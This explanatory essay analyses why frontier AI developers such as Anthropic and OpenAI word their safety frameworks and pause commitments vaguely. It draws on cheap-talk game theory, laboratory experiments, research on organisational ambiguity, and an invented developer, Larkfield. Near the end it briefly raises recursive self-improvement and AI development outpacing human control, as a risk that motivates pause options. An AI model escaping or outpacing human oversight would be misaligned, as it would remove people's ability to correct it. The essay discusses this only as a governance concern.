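# Why AI Developers Make Vague Safety Commitments: Strategic Ambiguity and Its Incentives

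## What a vague safety commitment is and what a firm chooses between

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2023, several of these companies have published safety frameworks, policies that set out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. For instance, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or its developer might lose control of it. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

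Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Other companies pledged to write their own at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and add that most such efforts are still voluntary.

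A typical framework names some dangerous abilities, describes how the company will test for them, lists protections and states who decides. It rests on an if-then rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Anthropic's policy by someone who worked on the concept in 2023 with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, summarizes the rule roughly like this: a company declares that a model with ability X is unsafe to train unless protections Y are in place, and the declaration then forces the company to hurry up with Y. A company that takes the rule seriously has to stop if it lacks Y. A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are missing.

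OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a safety commitment based on two levels of dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In computer security, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. At that level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

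The clause became relevant to a real case in August 2026, when The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra. Ten days later, OpenAI said that it had paused about two weeks of training, had put its largest training run on hold, and was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

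Someone who knew everything that happened inside OpenAI that August could still argue either that it kept its promise or that it broke it. OpenAI began to stop before it had made a formal finding, which is earlier than the promise required. But it stopped only part of the work, and the phrase "further development" leaves unclear whether that is enough. OpenAI also writes the standard that ends the halt.

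### What makes a promise vague

A vague commitment is a promise whose wording doesn't settle, in foreseeable cases, whether the firm has kept it. Such cases include a model that is somewhat dangerous, or safeguards that work most of the time. The definition is limited to foreseeable cases because any promise can be unclear in a situation nobody thought of.

A safety promise is vague if someone with all the facts still could not say whether the firm kept it. If the only obstacle is that the facts are hidden, the problem is secrecy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Outsiders cannot count the recipients, but an auditor with access could do so quickly. In the same document, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in cases its firmer promises do not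 cover. Even an auditor with full access could not determine whether the company had honoured that commitment.

Wording like this is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that most attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions, including pausing. Some of the same companies set clear intervals for testing, whether or not those intervals are short enough. Microsoft commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean developer, sets the interval at three months, or sooner if a model's performance rises sixfold.

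A conditional promise can be as exact as one with a date, though people often call such promises vague because the condition sounds like an escape route, which it sometimes is. In 2024 Anthropic committed to a full round of safety tests after either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Anthropic did not have to run the tests before one of those points, and clearly had to afterwards. One of its current promises is less exact. Anthropic, which withdrew its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, now says that if it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case for safety, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This condition is vague because it depends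 on what Anthropic itself believes about its lead, and Anthropic never states how large that lead must be.

Broad commitments also get mistaken for vague ones. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms (contract clauses against criticising the company) on employees, former employees or job candidates if those terms could deter them from raising safety concerns in public. The promise covers thousands of people and contracts that nobody has drafted yet. People may disagree in borderline cases about what "could" deter someone, but a single contract that forbids a former employee to talk about safety would ordinarily break the promise.

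A vague commitment differs from a false promise, which the speaker never meant to keep, and from a promise the speaker meant but broke. A speaker can make a precise promise without meaning to keep it, or make a vague one sincerely. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. It is unclear whether xAI was insincere when it wrote the commitment or changed its mind later. Stelling and colleagues could describe this as a failure to follow through only because the commitment was clear enough to show that xAI had not kept it.

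### One promise, written twice

An invented case makes the choice easier to see. Larkfield is an imaginary frontier developer that worries, or wants others to think it worries, that its models could help amateurs make a pathogen. It could write:

> Before we release a model, an outside laboratory will give a harmless stand-in task to two groups of novices, one using the model and one using only a search engine. If the model group's success rate is more than 10 percentage points higher, we will not release the model until we have added safeguards and a repeat test shows a gap of 10 points or less. We will publish every result within 30 days.

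Or it could write:

> We will rigorously assess our models for biological risk before release. If a model provides meaningful uplift to malicious actors, we may consider delaying its release, and we will apply further safeguards as appropriate.

In AI safety, "uplift" means the help a model gives beyond what other tools already offer. The key phrases in the second version come from real frameworks. Stelling and colleagues quote "meaningful uplift" as a typical threshold that companies leave undefined. Larkfield's third option is to publish nothing on the subject.

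Now suppose the laboratory runs the test three weeks after a rival released a similar model, and finds a gap of 14 points.

Under the precise promise, Larkfield has to wait unless it amends its safety framework, which it can do because the framework is a company document. Anthropic went through nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. But Larkfield would have to amend in public, and after a 14-point result everyone would understand why. Precision also exposes a firm to blame for small lapses. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. That delay would not have broken a promise to test "regularly". Anthropic's next policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That may well be true, but one would also expect a firm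 to loosen a precise promise after being embarrassed by it.

In return, Larkfield benefits from other people being able to form definite expectations. A regulator who reads the first version knows what should happen at 14 points, and learns something about Larkfield if it does happen. The first version can also fail in the other direction. If a result is 9 points but includes an alarming detail that the test's designers had not thought of, Larkfield can release the model without breaking its promise.

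The vague promise leaves Larkfield free to do nearly anything, including releasing the model, delaying it, or adding a filter and releasing it next week. A critic who wants to accuse the company of bad faith has to argue first that 14 points is "meaningful" and then that "may consider" obliged anybody to do anything. According to Stelling and colleagues, outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do under such a commitment, to judge whether its planned response is adequate, and to determine afterwards whether it kept the commitment. The vagueness also hurts Larkfield, though less obviously. A customer who took the second version as a promise to hold back dangerous models will feel cheated by the release, and the company cannot point to a sentence that proves the customer wrong.

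If Larkfield says nothing, it keeps the most freedom and has no commitment to break. Outsiders then judge it by what they already assume about similar companies. How much blame it gets for its silence depends on whether anyone had reason to expect a statement. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that pledged at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one either, but they had never signed the pledge, so they broke no promise.

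Staying silent is also becoming harder for the largest developers. California now requires them to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must supply a framework to the regulator. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May 2026, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with both sets of rules. A duty to publish removes silence from Larkfield's three options, but does much less to settle which of the other two it will choose.

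Companies rarely pick one option for a whole document. Anthropic commits to a risk report every three to six months, but in the same document it commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI defines severe harm unusually concretely, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it requires only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. An internal advisory group judges whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group. In these two documents, at least, the companies are exact about reports and definitions but less exact about what would oblige them to stop. It therefore makes more sense to ask why a particular sentence is vague than to ask whether a whole framework is.

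### Vagueness and intent

Strategic ambiguity is imprecise wording that a speaker chooses because the imprecision serves the speaker's aims. The term covers both ambiguous phrases, which have two or more distinct meanings, and vague phrases, which have unclear boundaries. Because the definition includes a motive, a commitment's wording alone can't establish that it is strategically ambiguous.

Some imprecision is just bad drafting. In February 2026, Anthropic described a threshold at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, which is a different and probably lower bar. Anthropic settled on the first meaning within six weeks. In July it revised the threshold again and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". These revisions look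 much more like a struggle with a hard definition than deliberate vagueness.

Other imprecision comes from ignorance. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will then be enough. This is plausible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Anyone at Larkfield who had to defend the figure of 10 points would face the same difficulty. Stelling and colleagues criticize discretionary wording but accept that it may be pragmatic for this reason. However, a firm that knows what it ought to promise, and would rather not, can give the same explanation.

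So a vague sentence is weak evidence of intent. It is still worth asking what a firm stands to gain from one, because Larkfield would have plenty of reasons to prefer its second version even if nobody there set out to mislead:

- Publishing a promise costs next to nothing, so readers have grounds to doubt any exact figure in it, and rough words may be all that Larkfield can get them to believe.
- Regulators, customers, investors and employees read the same text, and loose wording lets each of them find in it more or less what they hoped for.
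- Researchers who care about safety may choose an employer by its promises, which gives Larkfield a reason to sound committed whether or not it wants to be bound.
- With rivals close behind, the freedom to decide later is worth money.
- A court or a regulator can hold an exact sentence against a company more easily than a loose one.
- Missing a published number is embarrassing in a way that falling short of an aspiration is not, a problem familiar to executives who forecast their company's earnings.
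- When several companies draft a pledge together, the wording has to be something that the most reluctant of them will sign.
- A document can satisfy outsiders while the engineers carry on as before, and in that case fine words commit the company to very little.

Firms also have reasons to make exact commitments, chiefly that they want to be believed by people who have learned to discount promises that are easy to make. But when both sides expect to keep dealing with each other, an open-ended promise may work better for everyone than an exact one.

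## Why talk that costs nothing becomes vague

Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the previous section, might publish an exact figure for how safe its new AI model is and find that nobody believes it. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, that nobody can verify and that bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the listener knows the speaker wants something different, the speaker can often use such messages to convey a range, but not an exact figure.

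In their game, a sender learns a fact that the receiver can't see, called the state, and sends the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action, which determines how well both of them do. In Larkfield's case, the state s is how safe its AI model is, from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). The receiver could be a regulator who decides how freely Larkfield may deploy the model, also from 0 to 1. The regulator wants an action a that equals s. Larkfield wants a to equal s + b, where the bias b is the extra safety it would like the regulator to see. Both sides know the rules, including the size of b.

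If b is 0.05 and the regulator takes exact figures at face value, Larkfield will report a true state of 0.60 as 0.65 and get what it wants. The regulator can respond by subtracting 0.05 from whatever Larkfield says, but then Larkfield will say 0.70. As long as each level of safety has its own message, Larkfield will prefer the message for a slightly safer AI model, however the regulator decodes the figures. So exact reporting can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which each side does the best it can given what the other is doing.

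Reports given as ranges can remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. If Larkfield can only choose between "some concerns" and "safe", it has to exaggerate by a lot or not at all, and a large exaggeration may get it more freedom than it wants. A firm that wants to seem a little safer than it is may still not want a regulator to approve something that will later harm the firm. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their game has this form, in which the sender effectively reports only the range that contains the state. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

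### A worked example

In the standard version of the game, every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and each player's loss is the squared distance between the action and that player's ideal. So the regulator loses (a − s)² and Larkfield loses (a − s − b)². If the regulator knows only that s lies in some range, its best action is the midpoint of that range.

At the border between two ranges, Larkfield has to be indifferent between the two messages, or it would start using one of them on the wrong side of the border. So its ideal action there has to lie halfway between the middles of the two ranges. If one range runs from s₀ to s₁ and the next from s₁ to s₂, this means:

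s₁ + b = ½ [ (s₀ + s₁)/2 + (s₁ + s₂)/2 ]

which simplifies to:

s₂ − s₁ = (s₁ − s₀) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the narrowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

With b = 1/20, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so Larkfield can use at most three different messages. The three ranges have widths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. The labels below are invented, since any three words would do.

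| Larkfield's message | True state | Regulator's action |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 0.07 |
| "Some concerns" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.47) | 0.30 |
| "Safe" | 7/15 to 1 | 0.73 |

If the true state is 0.40, Larkfield would like an action of 0.45. It tells the truth because an honest report leads to an action of 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while calling the AI model "safe" leads to 0.73, which is 0.28 too high.

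The most flattering message is also the least informative, because "safe" covers more than half of the scale, including AI models slightly below average, while "dangerous" covers only a narrow band at the bottom. A regulator should therefore learn more from a damaging admission than from a reassurance.

A larger bias leaves room for fewer messages. At b = 1/10 there are at most two, with the border at 0.3, and at b = 1/4 or more Larkfield can't convey anything. Three messages is only the maximum for b = 1/20, because there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's words carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Economists call this babbling.

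Larkfield doesn't profit from being imprecise in this game. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, point out that the sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b², so anything that leaves the regulator less informed hurts Larkfield as much as it hurts the regulator. With three messages, each side loses about 0.016 more on average than it would if Larkfield could commit to telling the exact truth. Larkfield is imprecise because nobody would believe it otherwise. It would accept some loss in exchange for a way to be believed, which costly signals can provide.

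### Coarse messages and vague ones

None of the three messages in the table is vague in the ordinary sense. Lipman (2025) distinguishes being vague from giving little information in *Why is Language Vague?* (first written in 1999). Saying that someone is taller than six feet gives less information than stating their exact height, but it still picks out a definite set of people. Calling someone "tall" is vague because no known height separates tall people from everyone else.

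If Larkfield published a three-grade scale with borders at 2/15 and 7/15, an auditor who knew the true state could always name the right grade. Crawford and Sobel's model can explain why a firm would offer three grades instead of an exact number, but not why it would use a phrase like "meaningful uplift", whose border nobody can identify.

Lipman tries to explain why people use vague words at all, and the abstract of his paper reads, in full, "I don't know." He considers the case where speaker and listener want the same thing, so neither has a reason to hide anything. Suppose you have to describe Mr X to a friend who is picking him up at the airport, and you can use only one of two words. Your friend can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone. The best you can do is say one word if Mr X is above the median height and the other if he is below it. Your friend then approaches the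 tallest or the shortest person there, depending on the word. If Mr X is standing with two strangers and all heights are equally likely, your friend finds him 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a blind guess.

Making the border fuzzy can't improve on this. Lipman models a vague word as one the speaker uses with some probability, which for "tall" rises gradually with height. But a speaker who randomizes is mixing several exact rules, and their average result can't be better than the result of the best rule.

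Lipman concludes that the theory is missing something, since people clearly find vague words useful. He suggests that people can't foresee every situation, which is why contracts use terms like "taking appropriate care", and that they often have only a vague view of the world to communicate. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) compares his result with an account in which vague words can carry strictly more information than precise ones. If you glimpsed someone from far away, you could call them "tall" to convey that greater heights are more likely, without committing to an exact cutoff you can't vouch for. Lipman replies that you could in principle report your exact probabilities. The account therefore depends on that being harder than using a vague word, as it surely is for people and companies.

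A vague word can be useful even between people who trust each other completely, which is another reason not to read intent into every vague phrase in a safety framework.

### When garbled messages help

A biased speaker can sometimes convey more through an unreliable channel than through a reliable one. Blume, Board and Kawamura credit the idea to the economist Roger Myerson, who imagined a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent. Because of this doubt, the sender and receiver can communicate in a case where reliable messages would have failed.

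In their version, Blume and colleagues add a small chance that a random message replaces the one the sender chose. At b = 1/10, the reliable channel supports two messages, with the border between them at 0.3. If one message in 126 is random, three become possible, with borders at 0.04 and 0.32. Senders with the worst news use nearly all of the available words, so a random message almost always looks like an admission of danger. A regulator who reads such an admission has to allow for a mistake, and chooses an action of 0.10 instead of the 0.02 that would follow a reliable admission. Larkfield is willing to report its worst news because the regulator's reaction is milder.

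The regulator's average loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200, an improvement of less than 3%. The finer division into ranges would have helped about three times as much on its own, but the errors cancel about two-thirds of that gain. Noise matters more when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, where only a noisy channel lets the sender convey any information.

This is a weak defense of vague corporate wording, because the sender in this game doesn't control the errors, whereas Larkfield chooses its own words. *Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2014) studies a sender who can take advantage of such errors. In its model, a message is a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver reads it with some error, usually small. Suppose Larkfield's AI model is either safe or unsafe. If it is safe, Larkfield sends a 1. If it is unsafe, the clearest message is 0.

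In one of Blume and Board's examples, the chance that the AI model is safe is 3/4, and the bias and the typical reading error are both 1/2. With these values, Larkfield sends a message of 0.26 when its AI model is unsafe. A careful reader still learns something from this message, but it is about a quarter of the way towards the one a firm with a safe AI model would send, and more readers will mistake it for good news. Blume and Board call this intentional vagueness and show that it increases with the conflict of interest in the equilibria they consider stable.

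Of these games, this one seems closest to a sentence such as "we may consider delaying its release". Some readers will take it as a promise, while others will notice that it doesn't promise anything. Blume and Board also find cases where the two sides could not communicate at all if language were perfectly clear, so some vagueness in the language can benefit everyone. But this does not justify a firm in adding more, because given how the regulator reads the messages, the regulator would always be best off if a firm with an unsafe AI model sent the clear 0.

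### What people do in the laboratory

Real speakers may be more honest than these games assume, or worse at strategy. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003, published 2006) tested the theory on students at UCLA. In each round, a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned the most when the action matched the secret number, and the sender earned the most when the action exceeded it by a bias d. No two students played each other more than once, so reputation could not affect their choices.

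The table shows how closely the messages tracked the secret number, where a correlation of 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all.

| Bias d | Correlation predicted | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

As Crawford and Sobel predict, senders revealed less when the bias was larger. But except at the smallest bias, they revealed more than the theory allows. Researchers call this pattern overcommunication.

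At the largest bias, receivers would have done better by ignoring the messages. They could have expected about 72 points a round by always choosing 5, but they averaged 66, while senders earned 37 points against a predicted 29. The messages contained real information, but receivers trusted them too much. In one set of rounds where the message was 5, for example, the secret number averaged only 3.25 and was most often 1. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning even in a session of 31 rounds.

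Other researchers have repeatedly found overcommunication. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) count it among the two regularities that 25 years of such experiments have established, along with the effect of the bias. A preference for honesty may explain less of it than one would hope. In *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) found that most of the truthful messages in their experiment were also the sender's best move, given what the sender believed about others. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had students in Taiwan play both the five-number game and a three-number version, and found behaviour closer to the theory in the simpler game. A company's lawyers and policy staff would probably be closer to the theory too.

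Cai and Wang's receivers saw only a single number, so senders could not be visibly imprecise. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010, published 2011) let some of their senders be visibly imprecise. They ran three versions of a game at Tilburg University, each with 32 people over 21 rounds. Two players each decide whether to contribute to a shared project whose value is low, intermediate or high. Only the leader knows the value. The leader decides first, and the follower sees that decision.

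When the value is intermediate, the players earn 90 points each if both contribute and 40 each if neither does. But if only the leader contributes, the follower earns 100 and the leader earns 30. So the leader wants the follower to think the value is high, because each player does better by contributing when it is.

In the first version of the experiment, the leader could send no message. In the second, the leader had to name a single value. When the true value was intermediate, these leaders told the truth only 28% of the time, and most of the others said it was high. In the third version, leaders could also name several values, such as "intermediate or high", or leave the message blank. Serra-Garcia and her colleagues call these messages vague, though in Lipman's terms most of them are only coarse. With these options, the share of rounds with an intermediate value in which leaders contributed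 and claimed a high value fell from 43% to 18%. Leaders sent a vague or blank message in about 40% of the intermediate rounds.

When the value really was high, however, most leaders said so. Followers mostly didn't grow suspicious when a leader said something other than "high" or left the message blank, although they could have inferred that the leader had a reason. When the leader had contributed, 87% of followers also contributed after the message "high", 71% after "intermediate or high" and 79% after a blank, but these differences were not statistically significant.

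Serra-Garcia and colleagues take this to mean that followers were somewhat naive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Followers did make a mistake when leaders combined a contribution with "intermediate or high", since the value was high in only two of those rounds, but there were only 15 such rounds. After a blank message, contributing was about as profitable as not contributing. The game also differs from Larkfield's situation in that misleading the follower can leave both players better off on average, and people may lie more easily when they think the lie does some good.

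Even so, the comparison between precise and vague messages suggests a risk in banning loose wording from safety frameworks. If speakers can no longer be vague and there is no added way to check their precise claims, some will replace a vague truth with a precise lie. *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (Wood, 2022) found something similar in a game with a biased sender. Senders were more accurate overall, and receivers trusted them more, when imprecise messages were available alongside precise ones.

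### How a safety framework differs from cheap talk

A published framework is only partly cheap talk, because outsiders can check some of it. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, economists have mostly studied two extremes: speakers who can lie freely, and speakers who can withhold information but can't lie. A developer publishing a framework is in the first position for some sentences and the second for others. If exact claims are believable only where someone can check them, that could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are more exact about reports than about what would make them stop. A simpler explanation is that publishing a report costs much less than halting a training run.

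Larkfield also writes for the same readers repeatedly. Cai and Wang made sure that players never met twice, but a regulator who reads Larkfield's fourth framework can remember what happened to the promises in the third. Larkfield therefore has a reason to protect its credibility that a one-time sender doesn't have.

The regulator also doesn't know b, the developer's bias. One developer may be desperate to release its AI models and another may worry about them as much as the regulator does, yet their frameworks can look much the same. Blume and colleagues describe Morgan and Stocken's (2003) variant of the game, in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's bias. Unbiased senders can then reveal sufficiently bad news exactly, which ordinary biased senders can never do.

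Larkfield doesn't know s precisely either. This may matter less than it seems, since Cai and Wang also ran sessions in which senders had only a noisy clue to the secret number, and the results barely changed. But those senders knew how unreliable their clue was, whereas a developer testing for an ability that no AI model has had before doesn't know how unreliable its tests are.

The biggest difference is that messages in the games are about facts, while a commitment is about what the speaker will do. We can extend the theory by letting s stand for how long a delay Larkfield would really accept, but promises may affect people in a way that reports don't. In a related experiment that Serra-Garcia and colleagues describe, both players decided simultaneously, so an informed leader could persuade the follower to contribute and then keep the money. Leaders did this when their messages were about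 the project's value, but they contributed significantly more when they had to talk about their own contribution. However, those leaders were individuals keeping their own word a minute later, whereas the people at a company who must decide whether to keep a promise may not have made it.

Finally, the sender in these games writes for one reader. Larkfield's framework has many readers, and a sentence that reassures one may alarm another.

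## One text read by several audiences

In the vaguer of its two promises, Larkfield says it "may consider delaying" an AI model that gives "meaningful uplift to malicious actors". This wording can win the company support from different audiences for different reasons. An investor can take it to mean that delays will be rare, since Larkfield hasn't promised any. A regulator may be glad that the company has a process, and a safety advocate may be glad that it mentions delay at all. A hospital that builds software on Larkfield's models will probably assume that someone checks them before release.

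Eisenberg, a communication scholar, argued in 1984 that organisations often do well to communicate ambiguously, and that clarity is the wrong standard for judging them. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023), a review of the research that followed, explains the reasoning. People with different aims can support the same statement if it is abstract enough. Vague goals also make change easier, because members can feel they are still pursuing the same goals as before. Finally, vague wording protects its writer, who can reject inconvenient interpretations and back out of a partnership without losing face.

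Eisenberg thought this kind of ambiguity depends on how far the writer has narrowed down what a particular reader will understand, so you can't find it just by looking for imprecise words. Even a detailed text can be ambiguous. People can also create ambiguity by accident and exploit it later. Larkfield's press office, for instance, might have taken advantage of ambiguity that its drafters didn't intend.

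### What happens after everyone agrees

*Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) examines how people at a British business school used an ambiguous goal, "internationalization", over three years, based on 34 interviews and observation of ten meetings. Nearly everyone thought internationalization was good for the school, but they disagreed about what it was. Senior academics took it to mean publishing in international journals, which they already did. Administrators wanted student exchanges and joint programmes with foreign schools. Junior academics liked the school's international reputation but had careers to establish and no time to work on it. Senior managers wanted accreditation from an international agency, which had withheld full approval partly because the teaching wasn't international enough.

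None of the groups changed its position in three years. Managers offered academics extra money for teaching abroad, and some academics took offence. One administrator described the work as "banging my head against a brick wall".

They did act together when the accreditors visited. Managers gave staff "hymn sheets" listing the points to make, and at rehearsals a commentator told academics to talk less about their research and more about international teaching. The school won its accreditation and turned to a national research assessment, which gave internationalization a new meaning. Jarzabkowski and colleagues conclude that ambiguity let people adopt the school's meaning for a while without giving up their own. That may be true, but people acted together only after an outside body had made the goal fairly specific and set a date for checking it.

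Ambiguity caused more trouble in the cultural organisation that Abdallah and Langley (2014) studied in *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning*. Its strategic plan applied a key word, "relevance", both to the organisation as a whole and to its programme. At first the ambiguity energised members, because each could carry out their own interpretation of the plan. Over time, the organisation contradicted itself and took on too much.

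Larkfield's readers are mostly outsiders, so they can't launch projects based on their own interpretations. But the company faces a similar problem when its test shows a gap of 14 percentage points and it must release the AI model or hold it back. The investor and the safety advocate can't both get what they expected, and the one who doesn't may feel deceived.

### When a second audience is listening

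Eisenberg's readers find different meanings in the same text. The economics paper *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) considers shrewder readers who know who else is reading. It adds a second receiver to the cheap-talk game described in the previous section. The sender knows which of two situations is true. Each receiver chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true situation. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each receiver.

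Suppose Larkfield's investors and its regulator both want to know whether its new AI model is powerful or modest. Larkfield wants investors to think the model is powerful and the regulator to think it is modest, whatever the truth. Both audiences also want to know whether the model passed a safety test, which we can treat as a separate game. The invented numbers below show Larkfield's payoff when an audience believes the truth, compared with zero when that audience believes the opposite. A negative number means Larkfield would rather lie.

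| What is true | Investors alone | Regulator alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model is powerful | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The AI model is modest | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| | | | |
| The AI model passed the test | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| The AI model failed the test | −4 | +1 | −3 |

An audience can believe Larkfield only if Larkfield benefits from telling the truth whether its AI model is powerful or modest. In private, Larkfield would tell investors that a modest model is powerful, and tell the regulator that a powerful one is modest. Since both audiences know this, neither learns anything. In public, any lie that helps Larkfield with one audience hurts it more with the other, so both can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their examples include a firm that wants to look profitable to bond-raters but poor to its union.

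Mutual discipline requires a developer to care about both audiences fairly equally. If Larkfield cared more about investors than about the regulator in both situations, it would call every AI model powerful, so its public statements would be uninformative too.

The safety test shows the opposite effect. In private, Larkfield would admit a failure to the regulator, perhaps because it wants help. In public, it would lose more from investors' reactions than it would gain from the regulator's, so it would claim that the AI model had passed. The regulator then learns nothing, because investors are listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that negotiations between heads of state might become empty posturing if they all took place in public. If the regulator's reaction to an honest admission were worth 5 to Larkfield instead of 1, Larkfield would admit the failure in public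 too, and investors would also learn the truth.

A regulator who wants to hear bad news may sometimes learn more from a confidential report than from a published one, even when firms can prove what they say. According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, provable claims rule out mutual discipline, but they create cases where a firm would reveal everything to each audience in private and not to both in public.

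Farrell and Gibbons also show why a speaker might prefer to reveal nothing to anyone. Their example is a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and wants to keep both. Each candidate will stay as long as she has a reasonable chance of getting the job. If the boss said who would get it, the other candidate would leave, so the boss gives no hint.

Larkfield could be in the same position over how powerful its AI model is. If it says nothing informative, investors might fund it anyway because they are more afraid of missing a breakthrough than of wasting money. The regulator might leave Larkfield alone because it worries more about imposing needless rules than about acting too late. One of these decisions will be right and the other wrong, so Larkfield gets 3 + 0 = 3 whatever the truth is. An honest public statement would be credible but earn it only 1. Both audiences know that Larkfield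 has told them nothing, and they act differently because they fear different mistakes.

### Do audiences punish vagueness?

If readers punished vague speakers, firms would have less reason to be vague. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and van Houweling, 2009) tested whether voters do this, using survey experiments that varied how precisely political candidates stated their positions. On average, vagueness did not put voters off, and it may have attracted them. Without party labels, vague candidates tended to appeal to voters who didn't mind risk or were unsure of their own views. Vagueness did even better with party labels, because voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was close to their own position but didn't assume the worst about one from the other party.

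Vagueness could help a developer with a reputation for caring about safety, since sympathetic readers may fill the gaps in its promises generously. But the evidence from elections is mixed. USApp's *Candidates in the upcoming 2018 US House election* (2018) advises House candidates to take clear and consistent positions to win the most votes. Survey respondents also lose nothing by preferring a vague candidate, whereas investors and business customers have money at stake and can ask for details before they commit it.

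Some customers do get details, such as OpenAI's statement to business customers that "we don't train our models on your organization's data by default", which is clear enough for a customer to complain if it is false. The statement comes from one of 75 documents that De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed in *What is Safety?* They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept 25 relevant documents from each.

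De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would be accountable for actual harm. Google, for instance, says it wants to help shape "regulation that encourages innovation and maximizes the benefits of AI while mitigating risks". Regulators can read this as support for regulation, while investors can read it as support for innovation. Google is much clearer about legal liability, which could cost it a lot of money. It says governments should be cautious and change the general rules only after thorough research shows that existing law has failed.

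The study can't show that the companies chose their wording to please several audiences at once. De and colleagues interpreted the texts but didn't ask readers how they had understood them. They also say they can't be certain whom the companies were writing for.

### The slowdown statements of mid-2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a statement about possibly slowing AI development, and people immediately disagreed about what the companies had said.

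Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, on 4 June. They reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. They also warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, perhaps faster than people can control them. They wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

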